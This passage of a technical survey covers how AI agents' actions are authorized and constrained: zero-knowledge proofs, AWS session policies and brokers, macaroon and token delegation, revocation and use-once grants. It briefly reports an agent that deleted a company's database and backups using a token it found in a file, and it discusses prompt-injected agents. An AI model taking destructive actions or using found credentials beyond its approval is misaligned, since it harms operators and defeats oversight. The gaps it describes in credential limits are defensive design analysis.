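| Proof size | 805 bytes | 608 bytes | 238–250 KB |
| Trusted setup | For each circuit | None | None |
| Proof resists quantum attack | No | No | Yes |

Gabbay proposes compiling policies written in first-order logic directly into equations, without simulating a computer. Each certificate would name the policy, the compiler version and the approved verification key. The approach could combine the expressiveness of *Prezta* with smaller circuits, but Gabbay gives no measurements.

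Like logical derivations, these proofs only work for rules that can be stated exactly. They can't establish whether a message is appropriate for a client, to use Gopalakrishna's example. A company could ask a language model to judge this, as one of the evaluators in He and Yu's framework might, but proving that the model ran correctly is still slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof also wouldn't show that the model's judgment was right.

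### Setup, policy changes and quantum computers

Before anyone can use a Groth16 circuit, somebody has to generate its proving and verification keys from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs of false statements. According to the UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), either a trusted party must carry out such a setup or the participants must do it together through a secure computation. If the agent's operator ran it alone, the verifier would have little reason to believe the proofs.

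Groth16 also needs a new setup for each circuit. A company that adds a condition to its rule about idle machines has to compile a new circuit, repeat the setup and distribute new keys. It can make a number that changes often, such as a spending limit, a public input to avoid repeating these steps each time the number changes. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) lists PLONK among the proof systems with a universal setup, which serves many circuits. In *Prezta*, a policy change takes about two seconds to compile and requires only a newly signed identifier.

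An attacker with a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind Groth16 and Bulletproofs and forge proofs. This is less urgent than the threat to encrypted messages, which an attacker can record now and decrypt later, because a forged proof can obtain a credential only while gateways still accept that kind of proof. However, old proofs would become worthless as audit evidence unless the company could show that they predate such computers.

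Resistance to quantum attack mainly makes proofs larger. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, built the same credential scheme on both kinds of cryptography. The conventional version has proofs of 7.3 KB that take about 36 milliseconds to verify. The quantum-resistant version has proofs of 157.9 KB that take only 3.8 milliseconds to verify, and it needs no trusted setup. The signatures must also resist quantum attack. *Prezta*'s proofs resist it, but its prototype relies on RSA signatures, which don't, so Wei and colleagues would have to replace them.

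### When a signed derivation is enough

*Do You Need a Zero Knowledge Proof?* (Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2024) sets out to clarify when designers should use these tools and when they should avoid them. A company doesn't need one for machine 17 as first described, because Inventory, Roster and the verifier all belong to that company and there is nothing to hide from the verifier. A signed derivation takes less computation to produce, needs no setup, and lets an auditor see why the agent had permission. With a zero-knowledge proof, she would learn only that the agent knew some values that satisfied the policy.

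If an outside firm runs the verifier, the company can often have its own trusted service check the private facts and sign the statement "no regulated customer uses machine 17". The agent can then use this statement as a premise in an ordinary derivation, and the firm never sees the customers' names. However, the firm has to trust the service to apply the rule correctly. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need, but the firm still has to trust whoever signed the underlying customer records.

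The extra machinery therefore seems worthwhile in only two situations. In the first, the verifier must not see the facts but won't accept their owner's word that they satisfy the rule, as might happen between competitors or between a company and its regulator. In the second, the enforcement point is too weak to evaluate the policy itself, as in *Prezta*. Even then, Gopalakrishna notes that observers can still see which rule an agent invoked and how often, so a burst of checks against a trading limit reveals that somebody is trading.

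## Turning an approved boundary into a cloud credential

Cloud providers accept only their own credentials, so once a verifier has approved "terminate machine 17 within five minutes", the broker must restate that boundary in terms the provider can enforce. DTF, the voting framework by He and Yu, does this with AWS's Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials. STS can enforce some of the limits on terminating machine 17, but the broker has to enforce the rest.

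### Assuming a role

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a user or program can assume, or take on for a limited time. The role's trust policy specifies who may assume it, and its permissions policy specifies what they may then do. To let agents terminate idle machines, an administrator could create a role with permission to terminate any machine in the account and a trust policy that lets only the broker assume it.

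The broker obtains a credential by calling the STS operation described in AWS's *AssumeRole*. It names the role and can attach a session policy, a further set of rules that applies only to this session. STS returns two keys and a session token, which together make up the temporary credential. The session may do only what both policies allow:

session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

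A session policy can therefore narrow a role but not widen it. If a bug made the broker add permission to delete the payroll database to the session policy, AWS would still refuse the deletion because the role doesn't grant that permission.

AWS describes an exception for resources, such as storage buckets, that can have their own policies. If a resource's policy names the session itself, the session policy doesn't limit the permissions that the resource's policy grants. The session's identifier includes its name, so a broker can make such a policy hard to write in advance by giving each session a new, unpredictable name.

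The session policy and duration are both optional. A session without a policy has all the role's permissions, and the default duration is one hour. If a bug made the broker omit both, it would get a one-hour credential that could terminate every machine in the account, and STS would not report an error. DTF's scope condition catches the bug only if the broker applies it to the request it actually sends to STS.

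### A session policy for machine 17

Suppose the billing team owns machine 17, and the verifier approves its termination at 10:00 on 7 December 2026. The broker could attach this session policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-central-1:111122223333:instance/i-0123456789abcde17",
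    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/team": "billing"},
      "StringNotEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production"},
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-07T10:05:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, and the long string after "Resource" is the full name of machine 17. The conditions refer to tags, which are labels that a company attaches to its machines. The machine must have the billing team's tag and must not have a production tag, and the time must be before 10:05. With this credential, AWS would respond as follows:

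| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate machine 17 at 10:04 | Allowed | Both policies permit it |
| Terminate machine 18 at 10:04 | Refused | The role permits it, but the session policy doesn't |
| Stop machine 17 without terminating it | Refused | The session policy permits only termination |
| Terminate machine 17 at 10:04, after an engineer tags it "production" | Refused | The condition on the tag fails |
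| Terminate machine 17 at 10:06 | Refused | The cut-off has passed |
| Terminate machine 17 at 10:04 while customers are using it | Allowed | No condition concerns traffic |
| Terminate machine 17 at 10:04 without copying its disk | Allowed | No condition concerns the copy |

AWS evaluates a temporary credential's permissions at every request, according to its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, so the conditions on tags work like the state conditions in a PCFS procap. The agent can't use this credential to remove a production tag, because the session policy doesn't permit changing tags.

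The last two rows show the limits of the session policy. A policy can restrict terminations by conditions such as the machine's tags, type and location, but AWS has no condition for traffic. The company could have its monitoring system tag machines "traffic: none" and write the policy to require that tag. AWS would then check the tag at every call, but the tag might be out of date, and anyone who could edit tags could fake it. AWS also evaluates each call separately, so a policy can't require that the agent copied the disk first, and the broker has to check that instead.

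### Five minutes inside a fifteen-minute session

An STS session lasts at least 900 seconds (15 minutes), according to AWS's comparison of ways to get temporary credentials. The typical DTF credential lasts only 300 seconds for a destructive action and 120 seconds in an emergency. He and Yu write that their prototype enforces these limits through "short session duration and broker-side expiry checks", but session duration can't enforce them because the AWS minimum is longer than both. If DTF issues the credential for machine 17 at 10:00, it treats the credential as expired at 10:05, but AWS accepts the underlying keys until at least 10:15. In an emergency, the keys remain valid for at least 13 minutes after the approval expires.

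Only the broker's check can then enforce the shorter limit, and only if every call passes through the broker. An agent that held the keys could send the termination directly to AWS at 10:10, and AWS would carry it out. The broker therefore has to keep the keys and forward the agent's calls, as DTF's broker does. But He and Yu write that DTF's broker also exposes the credential to "the execution path", and they don't specify whether this includes the agent. If it does, the agent can use the credential for at least fifteen minutes instead of five.

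A time condition like the one in machine 17's session policy solves this problem more simply. AWS publishes an example policy that permits an action only between two dates, and a broker could write an exact cut-off into each session policy. He and Yu don't mention doing this. With a cut-off, AWS refuses the termination at 10:06 though the session is still open, so the time limit holds even if the agent has the keys.

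The termination call must still go through the broker, because the duties require a check that machine 17 has no active traffic immediately before the termination. If an approved action has no such duties, the agent could call AWS directly, and the broker would only issue the credential. The company would route fewer calls through the broker, but a stolen credential would be more useful to a thief.

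### Where AWS is too coarse

According to AWS's *Granting required permissions for Amazon EC2 resources*, EC2 has only "partial support" for limiting actions to particular resources. A policy can limit terminations to a specific machine, but permission to look up a machine's details has to cover all machines, as AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* explains. An agent that needs to look up machine 17 can therefore list every machine in the account. It can't damage anything this way, but the list would help a hijacked agent choose its next target.

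Some actions that change things have the same problem. A company can bring its own internet addresses to AWS, and the WithdrawByoipCidr action makes AWS stop advertising a range of them, so traffic to that range stops arriving through AWS. AWS lists no resource type for this action and only one condition, the region. If a company has a test range and a customer range in the same region, a credential for withdrawing the test range also works on the customer range. A missing resource type isn't always a problem. The action that resets the default encryption key for new disks also lacks one, but an account has only one such default in each region, so the agent can't pick the wrong one.

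The broker could hold the credential itself, compare the address range in the agent's call with the approved one, and make the call only if they match. Naming the address range in the policy wouldn't work, because AWS warns that if a statement names a resource that isn't valid for an action, every request for that action fails. The broker would also need to hold Railway's tokens and check calls in a similar way, because those tokens apparently don't restrict operations.

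AWS also limits session policies to 2,048 characters and doesn't raise the limit on request. The policy for machine 17 takes up 356 characters without spaces, and each additional machine adds 69, so a policy of this kind can list about 25 machines. He and Yu report that a typical session policy in their tests had three allow statements and two resource conditions, and that none was larger than 1.8 KB. That maximum is fairly close to the limit, given that each credential covered a single resource.

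If an agent has approval to terminate 40 machines, the broker can issue two credentials that together cover them. It could also tag the machines and write a policy that permits terminating anything with that tag, but then anyone who could tag another machine could extend the approval to it. The worst option would be a pattern that matches all 40 names, because it might also match machines that weren't approved.

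The broker can't always tell beforehand whether a policy will fit, because AWS also compresses the session policy and any session tags into a binary format with a separate size limit. A request can exceed this limit even if its text is short enough. The broker should treat such a failure as a refusal and never retry with a shorter policy that permits more.

### When a translation is faithful

A credential can be genuine and still allow more than anyone approved. Zhou and Zhang (2026) give an example in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A user permits an agent to send a specific summary to Alice. The system correctly records the content and the recipient in a policy, but issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts this credential, so the agent can send anything to anyone.

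Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the system violated as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects it permits. *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects they allow. The function α restates those effects in the policy's terms, for example by turning a call that contains a long machine ID into "terminate machine 17". A translation is faithful if the policy permits everything the translation allows. A faithful translation may allow less than the policy does, which prevents the agent from doing some useful work but doesn't give it extra power. The translation in the email example is not faithful, because ⟦*P*⟧ contains only "send *S* to Alice" and the credential also allows "send *S* to Bob".

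The approved boundary lets the agent terminate machine 17 before 10:05 if the machine has no active traffic and the agent has already copied its disk. The session policy alone isn't a faithful translation, because it also allows termination while customers are using the machine. Adding a broker that checks the duties before forwarding the call makes the translation faithful, as long as the agent can't bypass the broker. Zhou and Zhang's condition covers this case because *M*(*P*) includes enforcement rules as well as credentials.

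DTF's scope condition is similar, but it compares the credential with the boundary, not with the action's effects, so it wouldn't catch an action that does more than its name suggests. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume at Railway, it also deleted the backups stored there. If someone had approved "delete this volume" without knowing about the backups, and a broker had issued a credential for exactly that, the scope condition would still have held.

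Zhou and Zhang suggest describing each operation in an effect contract, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. A contract for Railway's delete operation could have listed the backups. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, its contract has to change even if the tool's name and inputs stay the same. Omitting an effect may let unauthorized behavior through, and listing one the tool can't have may block permitted work.

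Software can check the condition if the policy and the contracts are written in a simple enough logic, α never underestimates what a call might touch, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The check would be worth doing because none of the authorization proofs described so far covers the translation. An agent may have a valid derivation for terminating machine 17, but the broker could still write a session policy that covers every machine.

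### Gateways that check policy without a proof

Some systems already issue narrow credentials after a policy check, without requiring a proof. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes one that the software company built. Its credential gateway receives a signed token that shows which user delegated a task to which agent. The gateway queries a policy engine for what both may access, then obtains a credential with those limits from the service the agent is trying to use.

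In Red Hat's example, Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments and asks a summarizing agent to read files in S3, AWS's storage service. The agent is allowed to work for both departments, so the gateway assumes a role with a session policy that covers their folders, then gives the agent a 15-minute credential. Carol belongs to human resources, which the agent is not allowed to work for. When she delegates to the agent, they have no permissions in common, so the gateway denies the request without contacting AWS.

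Red Hat plans to support other services in the same way:

| Service | What the gateway would provide | What would enforce the limits |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (already built) | A session with a session policy | AWS |
| GitHub | A token for certain code repositories | GitHub |
| PostgreSQL databases | A temporary user with access to certain tables | The database |
| Remote login by SSH | A signed certificate for certain users and machines | The machine |
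| Slack | A filter for the agent's calls | The gateway |

The temporary database users would come from Vault, a program that stores secrets and can create short-lived accounts, or from OpenBao, its open-source version. Slack's permissions aren't fine-grained enough, so each call to Slack would have to go through the gateway.

Red Hat sensibly recommends starting with services that can enforce the limits themselves, but it overstates the protection by calling AWS "the backstop" if the gateway has a bug. AWS stops the agent from exceeding the session policy, but the gateway writes that policy. If a bug adds the finance folder to a session for Carol, AWS will let the agent read it. The role is the only limit that a gateway bug can't change, and it has to cover the files of every department the gateway serves.

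These credentials are also much broader than the one for machine 17. An agent that Alice asks to summarize one document can read everything in both departments' folders for 15 minutes. If Red Hat's gateway required a proof for each request, it could issue a credential for only that document. The incoming token already shows who delegated to whom, so the proof would only need to add signed statements about Alice's departments and the agent's permissions, along with the rule that combines them. An auditor could then recheck the gateway's decision, and a separate verifier could catch mistakes in applying the rule before the gateway requested credentials from AWS.

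In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a system from their company, Aurite AI, that runs in a few private pilots. The agent gets a short-lived credential that proves its identity but doesn't permit any particular action. Before it sends an email, for example, it asks the system for permission. The system checks the recipient and other details against a policy written in Cedar and returns "permit" or "deny", and the agent "proceeds or does not".

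In this example, the decision doesn't produce a credential for the mail service. If the agent already has a password for the service, a "deny" stops it only if its software enforces the decision. Exchanging each "permit" for a credential would fix this, provided the agent had no other way to log in.

The system is stronger on evidence. It signs a record of each decision and links it to earlier records by hashes. Each record identifies the version of the action's definition that applied. A customer can check these records with an independent tool, without relying on Aurite. But like any signed "allow", a record doesn't show whether the decision was correct. An authorization proof would let the customer check that.

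### Delay and outages

Getting a credential for each action doesn't take long. In DTF's tests, the broker's work, including the exchange with STS, took 41.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Quotas might be a bigger problem for a company with thousands of busy agents, since AWS limits how many requests per second STS accepts in each region. Agents could use each credential for several actions to stay within the quota, but then a credential would no longer correspond to a single approval.

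Oswal and Cadeddu found that keeping the evidence can add more delay. Each record builds on the one before, so requests have to wait in line if the system signs every record before it answers. They suggest returning the decision as soon as its record is safely in a queue and signing the record shortly afterward. They call this a security decision rather than a performance one because the agent may act before the record is protected against tampering.

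An outage is more serious. Oswal and Cadeddu want every request refused if the system is unreachable, so a failure in one place stops all the agents that depend on it. They accept this because a control that lets every request through when it fails protects a company only when nothing is wrong. In DTF, He and Yu run three copies of each component that handles live requests, spread over three groups of data centers.

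Copies of the broker don't help if the same problem disables them all. A large outage might take down the broker along with the systems an agent is trying to repair. DTF's emergency credentials wouldn't help then, because the broker issues those too. The company would have to keep some standing access for engineers so that they could get in without the broker.

A broker can also fail without anyone noticing. One of the components that Oswal and Cadeddu built to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported this because there were no errors, but a disconnected component doesn't produce any. A scope check in a broker could fail in the same way, and the failure would stay hidden as long as agents requested only what they were allowed. The company could test for this by regularly requesting a credential that the broker should refuse.

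### The broker as a target

Since a session policy can't widen a role, the broker's role must cover everything any agent might get approval for. If agents may propose terminating any machine in the account, the broker must be able to terminate all of them. The broker now holds the standing access that the agents used to have. Red Hat's gateway would also hold the master keys for GitHub and the root passwords for databases. An intruder who took over the gateway could use all of these without a proof, a case that He and Yu exclude by assuming that nobody has compromised the broker.

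Moving the access to the broker is still an improvement. The broker in DTF's prototype is about 900 lines of ordinary code and doesn't treat the text it reads as instructions, so the prompt injection that hijacks an agent wouldn't work on it. The company also has one component to guard instead of a key everywhere an agent runs. The PocketOS agent could use its token only because somebody had left it in a file.

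The company can limit the damage by giving separate brokers separate roles. The broker that terminates machines doesn't need access to databases, so an intruder who controls it can't get any. Each broker is another component to maintain, so this makes the most sense for the few permissions whose misuse could ruin the company.

Proofs can help detect a compromised broker. AWS includes a session's name in its logs of the calls made during that session, and the name can have up to 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal. If the broker always names the session with the hash of the approved proof, an auditor can compare the logs with the stored proofs and look for sessions without a matching proof. An intruder could reuse the hash of an older, genuine proof, so the auditor also has to check that the logged actions and times match the proof.

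Prevention requires a limit that the broker can't change. AWS lets an organization set policies that cap what the roles in its accounts may do, and a deny rule in such a policy overrides any permission granted elsewhere. The company could use one to forbid the broker's role from terminating any machine with a production tag. An intruder who controls the broker could still destroy test machines but not production machines, as long as the role also can't change tags.

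## Limits on a credential after it is issued: time, holder, uses and revocation

A credential that exactly matches its approval can still do harm later, and four limits address this. An expiry time guards against the agent using the credential after the facts have changed, and tying it to one holder guards against a thief using a copy. A cap on the number of uses guards against someone using it twice. Revocation lets the company cancel the credential early if it changes its mind.

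### What a short lifetime stops

Suppose a thief copies a key from a log at a random moment in its life and needs an hour to work out what it opens. For four key lifetimes, the table shows the thief's chance of using the key before it expires and how much an agent could do in each lifetime. The last column assumes that an agent takes 2.75 seconds to hand a task to another agent and get a result, the measured average that *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

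| Lifetime of the key | Average time left when the thief copies it | Chance that it still works an hour later | Agent exchanges that fit into the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 99.99% | About 11 million |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 96% | About 31,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% | About 1,300 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% | 109 |

Replacing the key every day does little to stop this thief, though it stops someone who finds the key in a backup months later. A lifetime of an hour or less stops both. The short lifetime also prevents an agent from acting on an old approval, such as permission granted on Monday to terminate a machine that is in use by Thursday.

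A short lifetime does much less against an agent that goes wrong while it holds a valid credential. Five minutes is enough for 109 exchanges, and the worst mistakes take only one call. A provider normally checks the token when the call begins, so an agent with a one-second credential could still have deleted PocketOS's database. One-second credentials would also be unworkable, because the model may take longer than that to choose its next step. The approved boundary has to limit the damage instead. For example, an agent whose credential only allows it to terminate machine 17 can do little damage, even in 109 exchanges.

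### Revoking a credential early

Suppose that at 10:00 Dana consents to terminating machine 17, and a minute later she learns that another team needs it. In a system built like PCFS, the credential would still work until it expired, even if she withdrew her consent.

*A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* (Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning) extends PCFS to LPCFS, which adds a table of revoked certificates. The verifier lists in each procap the certificates that the proof relied on, and the file system looks them up in the table at every access. Dana could revoke her consent without knowing which credentials depended on it, and all of them would stop working.

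These lookups take little time. Reading a file's metadata took 2.6 milliseconds with no certificates to look up, 3.1 with one and about 5 with a hundred. Table size made little difference up to 10,000 entries, the most that Morgenstern and colleagues tried. When they compiled a large software library, the lookups added about 4% to the total time.

A designer can therefore require a lookup at every access, or skip it and accept that a revocation may not take effect until the credential expires. There is little reason to skip the lookup in LPCFS, whose table is on the same computer as the files, but a cloud enforcement point might have to ask a distant server each time. If that server doesn't answer, refusing the request would let one outage stop every agent, while accepting it would let an attacker who can block the server keep using a revoked credential.

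AIP, Prakash's scheme for agent tokens, mostly relies on lifetimes under an hour instead of revocation. An agent's published identity document may give the address of a revocation list, but neither of the two reference implementations checks it. An hour seems too long to wait for a credential to expire, since a hijacked agent could complete over a thousand exchanges in that time. Waiting is probably tolerable for a five-minute credential. For a longer one, a broker that forwards the agent's calls is a good place to keep the revocation list, because it can check its own records before each call.

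Revocation also complicates audits. Expiry is part of the logic in LPCFS, but revocation is not, so a derivation that relies on Dana's revoked consent is still logically valid. The LPCFS verifier rejects that derivation only because it also checks the revocation table. An auditor who rechecks the approval for machine 17 also needs that table, including the time of each entry.

### Tying a credential to its holder

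The alternative to a bearer token is a token that contains its holder's public key. The enforcement point accepts the token only with a fresh signature made with the matching private key. This requirement, called proof of possession, makes a copy of the token useless by itself.

Requiring a private key to use the token might have saved PocketOS's database, since the agent found the token in a file. The agent couldn't have used the token if the key had been in a separate service that it had no access to. But if somebody had saved the key in the same file, the agent could have used both.

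Proof of possession doesn't help if the holder misbehaves. An agent hijacked by a planted email still has access to its key, and the software around the model will sign whatever call the model makes. Proof of possession also doesn't stop someone from recording a complete signed request and sending it again, unless the enforcement point remembers which requests it has already accepted. Prakash concedes that AIP's tokens don't prevent such replays while the tokens are still valid, and relies on encrypted connections and nonces instead.

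### Passing part of a task to another agent

An agent that needs help from another agent could share its private key, but the helper would then have all of the first agent's authority. The first agent could instead ask the broker for a new credential for the helper, which lets the verifier check the policy again but makes every handover depend on the broker. The first agent could also be allowed to make a narrower version of its own credential.

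Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, allow this with message authentication codes. Suppose the broker permits a lead agent to terminate the billing team's test machines before 10:30, and the lead agent gives a helper permission to terminate only machine 17. Let *K* be the broker's secret key, and let MAC(*k*, *m*) be the code for message *m* under key *k*.

*t*₀ = MAC(*K*, "terminate the billing team's test machines")

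*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "only before 10:30")

*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "only machine 17")

The broker computes the first two codes and gives the lead agent *t*₁. The lead agent computes *t*₂ and gives it to the helper with the three messages, but keeps *t*₁ to itself. The enforcement point has *K*, so it can recompute all three codes, compare the last one with *t*₂, and test each condition.

The helper can add another condition by using *t*₂ as the next key. It can't remove "only machine 17", because that would require *t*₁, which it can't work out from *t*₂. All the conditions must hold, so adding one can only narrow the credential. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that expiry is usually one such condition on the whole macaroon. The paper's design instead gives each permission a separate time limit. It also records who delegated to whom,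 and policies can use that record.

Macaroons have two weaknesses for agents. First, they are bearer tokens, without proof of possession. Second, an enforcement point needs *K* to check a macaroon, so every verifier holds the key that creates new ones, as Asor (2026) points out in *Agent Delegation Chain*. This is acceptable if the company runs the only enforcement point, but not if it has to give *K* to a dozen outside services.

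A proposal from June 2026 addresses both. In the scheme that Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes, a handover works as follows:

1. An issuer signs a root token that contains the lead agent's public key. The token lists the tools the agent may call, the permitted arguments, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers.
2. The lead agent writes a second token with the same or narrower limits, puts the helper's public key in it, and signs it.
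3. The helper presents both tokens, with a fresh signature made with its own private key.
4. The enforcement point checks the signatures, confirms that the second token is no broader than the first, and compares the call with the second token.

The enforcement point needs only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create tokens, and doesn't have to contact the issuer. The helper can see the root token but can't use it to call a tool, because that would require the lead agent's signature. Software can compare the two tokens because the limits on arguments come in a few fixed types. In a macaroon, these limits are free-form conditions that the target service evaluates.

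Niyikiza submitted the scheme as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but the IETF has not adopted it. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tokens, and Asor intends to merge a third version with Niyikiza's. The general approach therefore looks more settled than the format.

AIP takes the same approach with Biscuit tokens, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes as a sequence of signed blocks with rules in a small logic language. In Prakash's example, a person's system lets a lead agent search and send email for 30 minutes with a budget of $5. The lead agent passes only the search permission and $1 of that budget to a research agent. Checking a token after five handovers took less than a millisecond.

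Prakash also tried to widen tokens 100 times, by adding tools, raising budgets or extending expiry times, and AIP rejected every attempt. In a broader test of 600 attempts, 100 for each of six attacks, AIP again rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. The other two broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have: a limit on the number of handovers, and a requirement to state a reason for each one. The second rule is weak because AIP checks only that the reason isn't empty, so an agent could write "x". Most of these checks give the same answer every time, so repeating them 100 times adds little evidence.

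Narrowing a credential before handing it to a helper protects a company from a bad helper but not from a bad lead agent, which can pass on everything it has. The verifier also doesn't check the handover, so the helper may be an agent that the policy does not allow. If the policy depends on who carries out the action, the lead agent should have to submit a new proposal for each handover.

### Certificates that work only once

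Narrowing the budget in each token can't enforce a limit on total spending. In AIP, the lead agent with $5 could give $1 each to ten research agents. Every token would pass because its budget is below $5, but together the agents could spend $10. Enforcing the total requires tracking spending across all the tokens, which Prakash leaves to the surrounding software.

The simplest limit on uses is to allow only one. If a credential lets an agent pay an invoice, neither a short lifetime nor a tie to the agent's key stops the agent from paying the invoice twice. Proof-carrying authorization has the same problem, because ordinary logic lets a proof use a premise any number of times. Once Dana makes a statement, anyone can rely on it repeatedly.

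In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard invented, a proof uses up its premises. Morgenstern and colleagues added this to the logic of PCFS. Proofs can still reuse "Dana says *s*", but they can use "Dana once *s*" only one time. An implication can now also describe an exchange that consumes its conditions and produces something new.

Their example is an online film service. Alice is a member, which the user database says, so proofs can reuse it. To get a film she needs two exchanges:

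| Exchange | Statements used up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a ticket | The bank's statement that Alice has the money, and Alice's order for a ticket | Alice has one ticket |
| Using the ticket | The ticket, and Alice's request for a particular film | Alice may read the film for 30 days, and the service has a record of the purchase |

The proof relies on Alice's membership in both exchanges. She needs another ticket to get a second film, because the proof has used up the first one.

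The logic stops Alice from using her ticket twice in one proof, but not from writing two proofs that each use it once. LPCFS therefore keeps all use-once certificates in a central database in which only the file system can mark a certificate as used. When a program opens a file, LPCFS first checks the procap's other conditions and then does the following:

1. It locks the database.
2. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates in the proof.
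3. It confirms that the use-once certificates are all unused.
4. It marks them as used.
5. It saves the changes and unlocks the database.
6. It opens the file.

The second to fourth steps have to be atomic, meaning nothing else can happen in the database between them. Suppose Alice sends two requests at once, with two proofs that rely on the same ticket. Without the lock, both requests could pass the check before the ticket was marked as used, and Alice would get two films for one ticket. The lock makes the second request wait until the ticket has been marked, so that request fails the check.

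Atomicity also matters when a proof needs several use-once certificates. If LPCFS marked Alice's ticket as used and then found that somebody had already used her request for the film, she would lose the ticket without getting the film.

LPCFS marks the ticket as used before it opens the file. If it crashes between the two steps, Alice loses the ticket, but an administrator can restore it from the logs. In the reverse order, a crash would let her use the ticket again. For a payment or a deletion, a lost ticket is clearly better than one that can be used twice.

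A database alone could enforce single use without linear logic, as in Nexus, an earlier system that Morgenstern and colleagues cite. But Nexus's tools for writing and checking proofs didn't track which certificates could be used up, so a proof could look correct and then fail at access because it used one of them twice. An agent would have trouble repairing such a proof, since the checker would report no error.

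Marking a certificate as used is slow because it requires writing to the database. Reading a file's metadata took 156 milliseconds with one use-once certificate, compared with 2.6 milliseconds with none. This delay occurs once per certificate and would be negligible for an agent that takes seconds to choose an action.

The paper doesn't resolve a conflict in the film example. The logic lets Alice read the film as often as she likes for 30 days, but the procedure above refuses any procap whose use-once certificates have already been used. She apparently can't reopen the file with the same procap after closing it. A company that wants one approval to cover several uses would need to issue a separate, reusable credential when it marks the certificate as used.

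### Decision, grant and redemption

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines single use, expiry and revocation in EBL-Core, a set of requirements for systems that authorize AI agents' actions. EBL-Core separates three things that a single "allow" tends to merge: the decision, which establishes that the policy permits one exact action; the grant, which is the authority to carry out that action; and redemption, which is when somebody presents and uses the grant.

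The record of the decision, called an Execution Release Contract, gives no authority by itself, so stealing it gains a thief nothing. It contains hashes of the action, the evidence and the context, along with the policy versions and a period of validity. If the decision was to allow the action, an issuer can create a grant, which is always in one of four states:

| State | How the grant gets there | Usable |
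|---|---|---|
| ISSUED | The issuer creates it | Once |
| CONSUMED | Somebody redeems it successfully | No |
| EXPIRED | Its time runs out | No |
| REVOKED | Somebody cancels it | No |

A grant never leaves the last three states, so if Dana revokes a grant just as the agent uses it, whichever change comes first stands. The agent gets a refusal if the revocation comes first. If the redemption does, the action goes ahead and the grant stays CONSUMED, so the record doesn't falsely show that Dana stopped the action in time.

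Redemption repeats much of the decision. The action must be the approved one, the policy versions must be the same, and all the evidence must still be valid. EBL-Core is stricter here than PCFS because the context must be identical, not just sufficient. In the paper's example, an agent has a grant to transfer 7,500 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) from an account with a balance of 10,000. The balance is part of the context, so if another payment reduces it to 9,900, the grant fails even though the account still has enough money, and the agent has to ask for a new decision. On a busy account, this could happen so often that few transfers succeed. A PCFS-style condition that the balance is at least 7,500 would avoid the problem.

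Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation raced against a redemption. Each race ended in one valid state, and no action took place after a revocation. The implementation also gave the expected results in 34 tests of decisions and 15 tests of altered records and grant states. Writing the tests revealed that the program that made decisions and the program that checked them classified a request with no target differently.

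These results are for one kind of action, a financial transfer, and the program kept its grants in memory. One lock protected both the state of the grant and the simulated transfer, so two requests were unlikely to succeed. A real broker can't put a bank or a cloud provider under its own lock. If it marks the grant as consumed and crashes before sending the transfer, the transfer may never happen. If it sends the transfer first and crashes before marking the grant, it may send the transfer again. EBL-Core requires the grant to be consumed and the transfer made as one step but leaves each company to work out how, and the tests don't cover this problem.

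### What outlasts the credential

An agent can use a short-lived credential to create access that outlasts it. For example, if an agent gets a five-minute credential to create an access key for a test script, the key may work for years after the credential expires. The same can happen when the agent creates an account, another agent, or a virtual machine with its own permissions. None of the four limits on the original credential applies to what the agent creates with it.

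Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give an example in which every ordinary check succeeds. For one task, an agent may spend $20 on an isolated machine that can only read data. The agent orders the right product, pays the correct amount and receives the machine. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A check on the order can't detect this, because the same order could have produced a harmless machine.

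Cloud providers already guard against some such cases. AWS, for instance, separates permission to launch a machine from permission to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want one procedure for all providers and kinds of resource, and divide it into six steps:

1. The agent proposes to acquire something.
2. The broker reserves the money or quota.
3. The broker sends the order to the provider.
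4. The broker puts whatever comes back into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. A resolver, a program written for that provider, asks the provider what the new resource can actually do. If a relevant property is unknown, the resolver assumes the worst case or refuses the resource.
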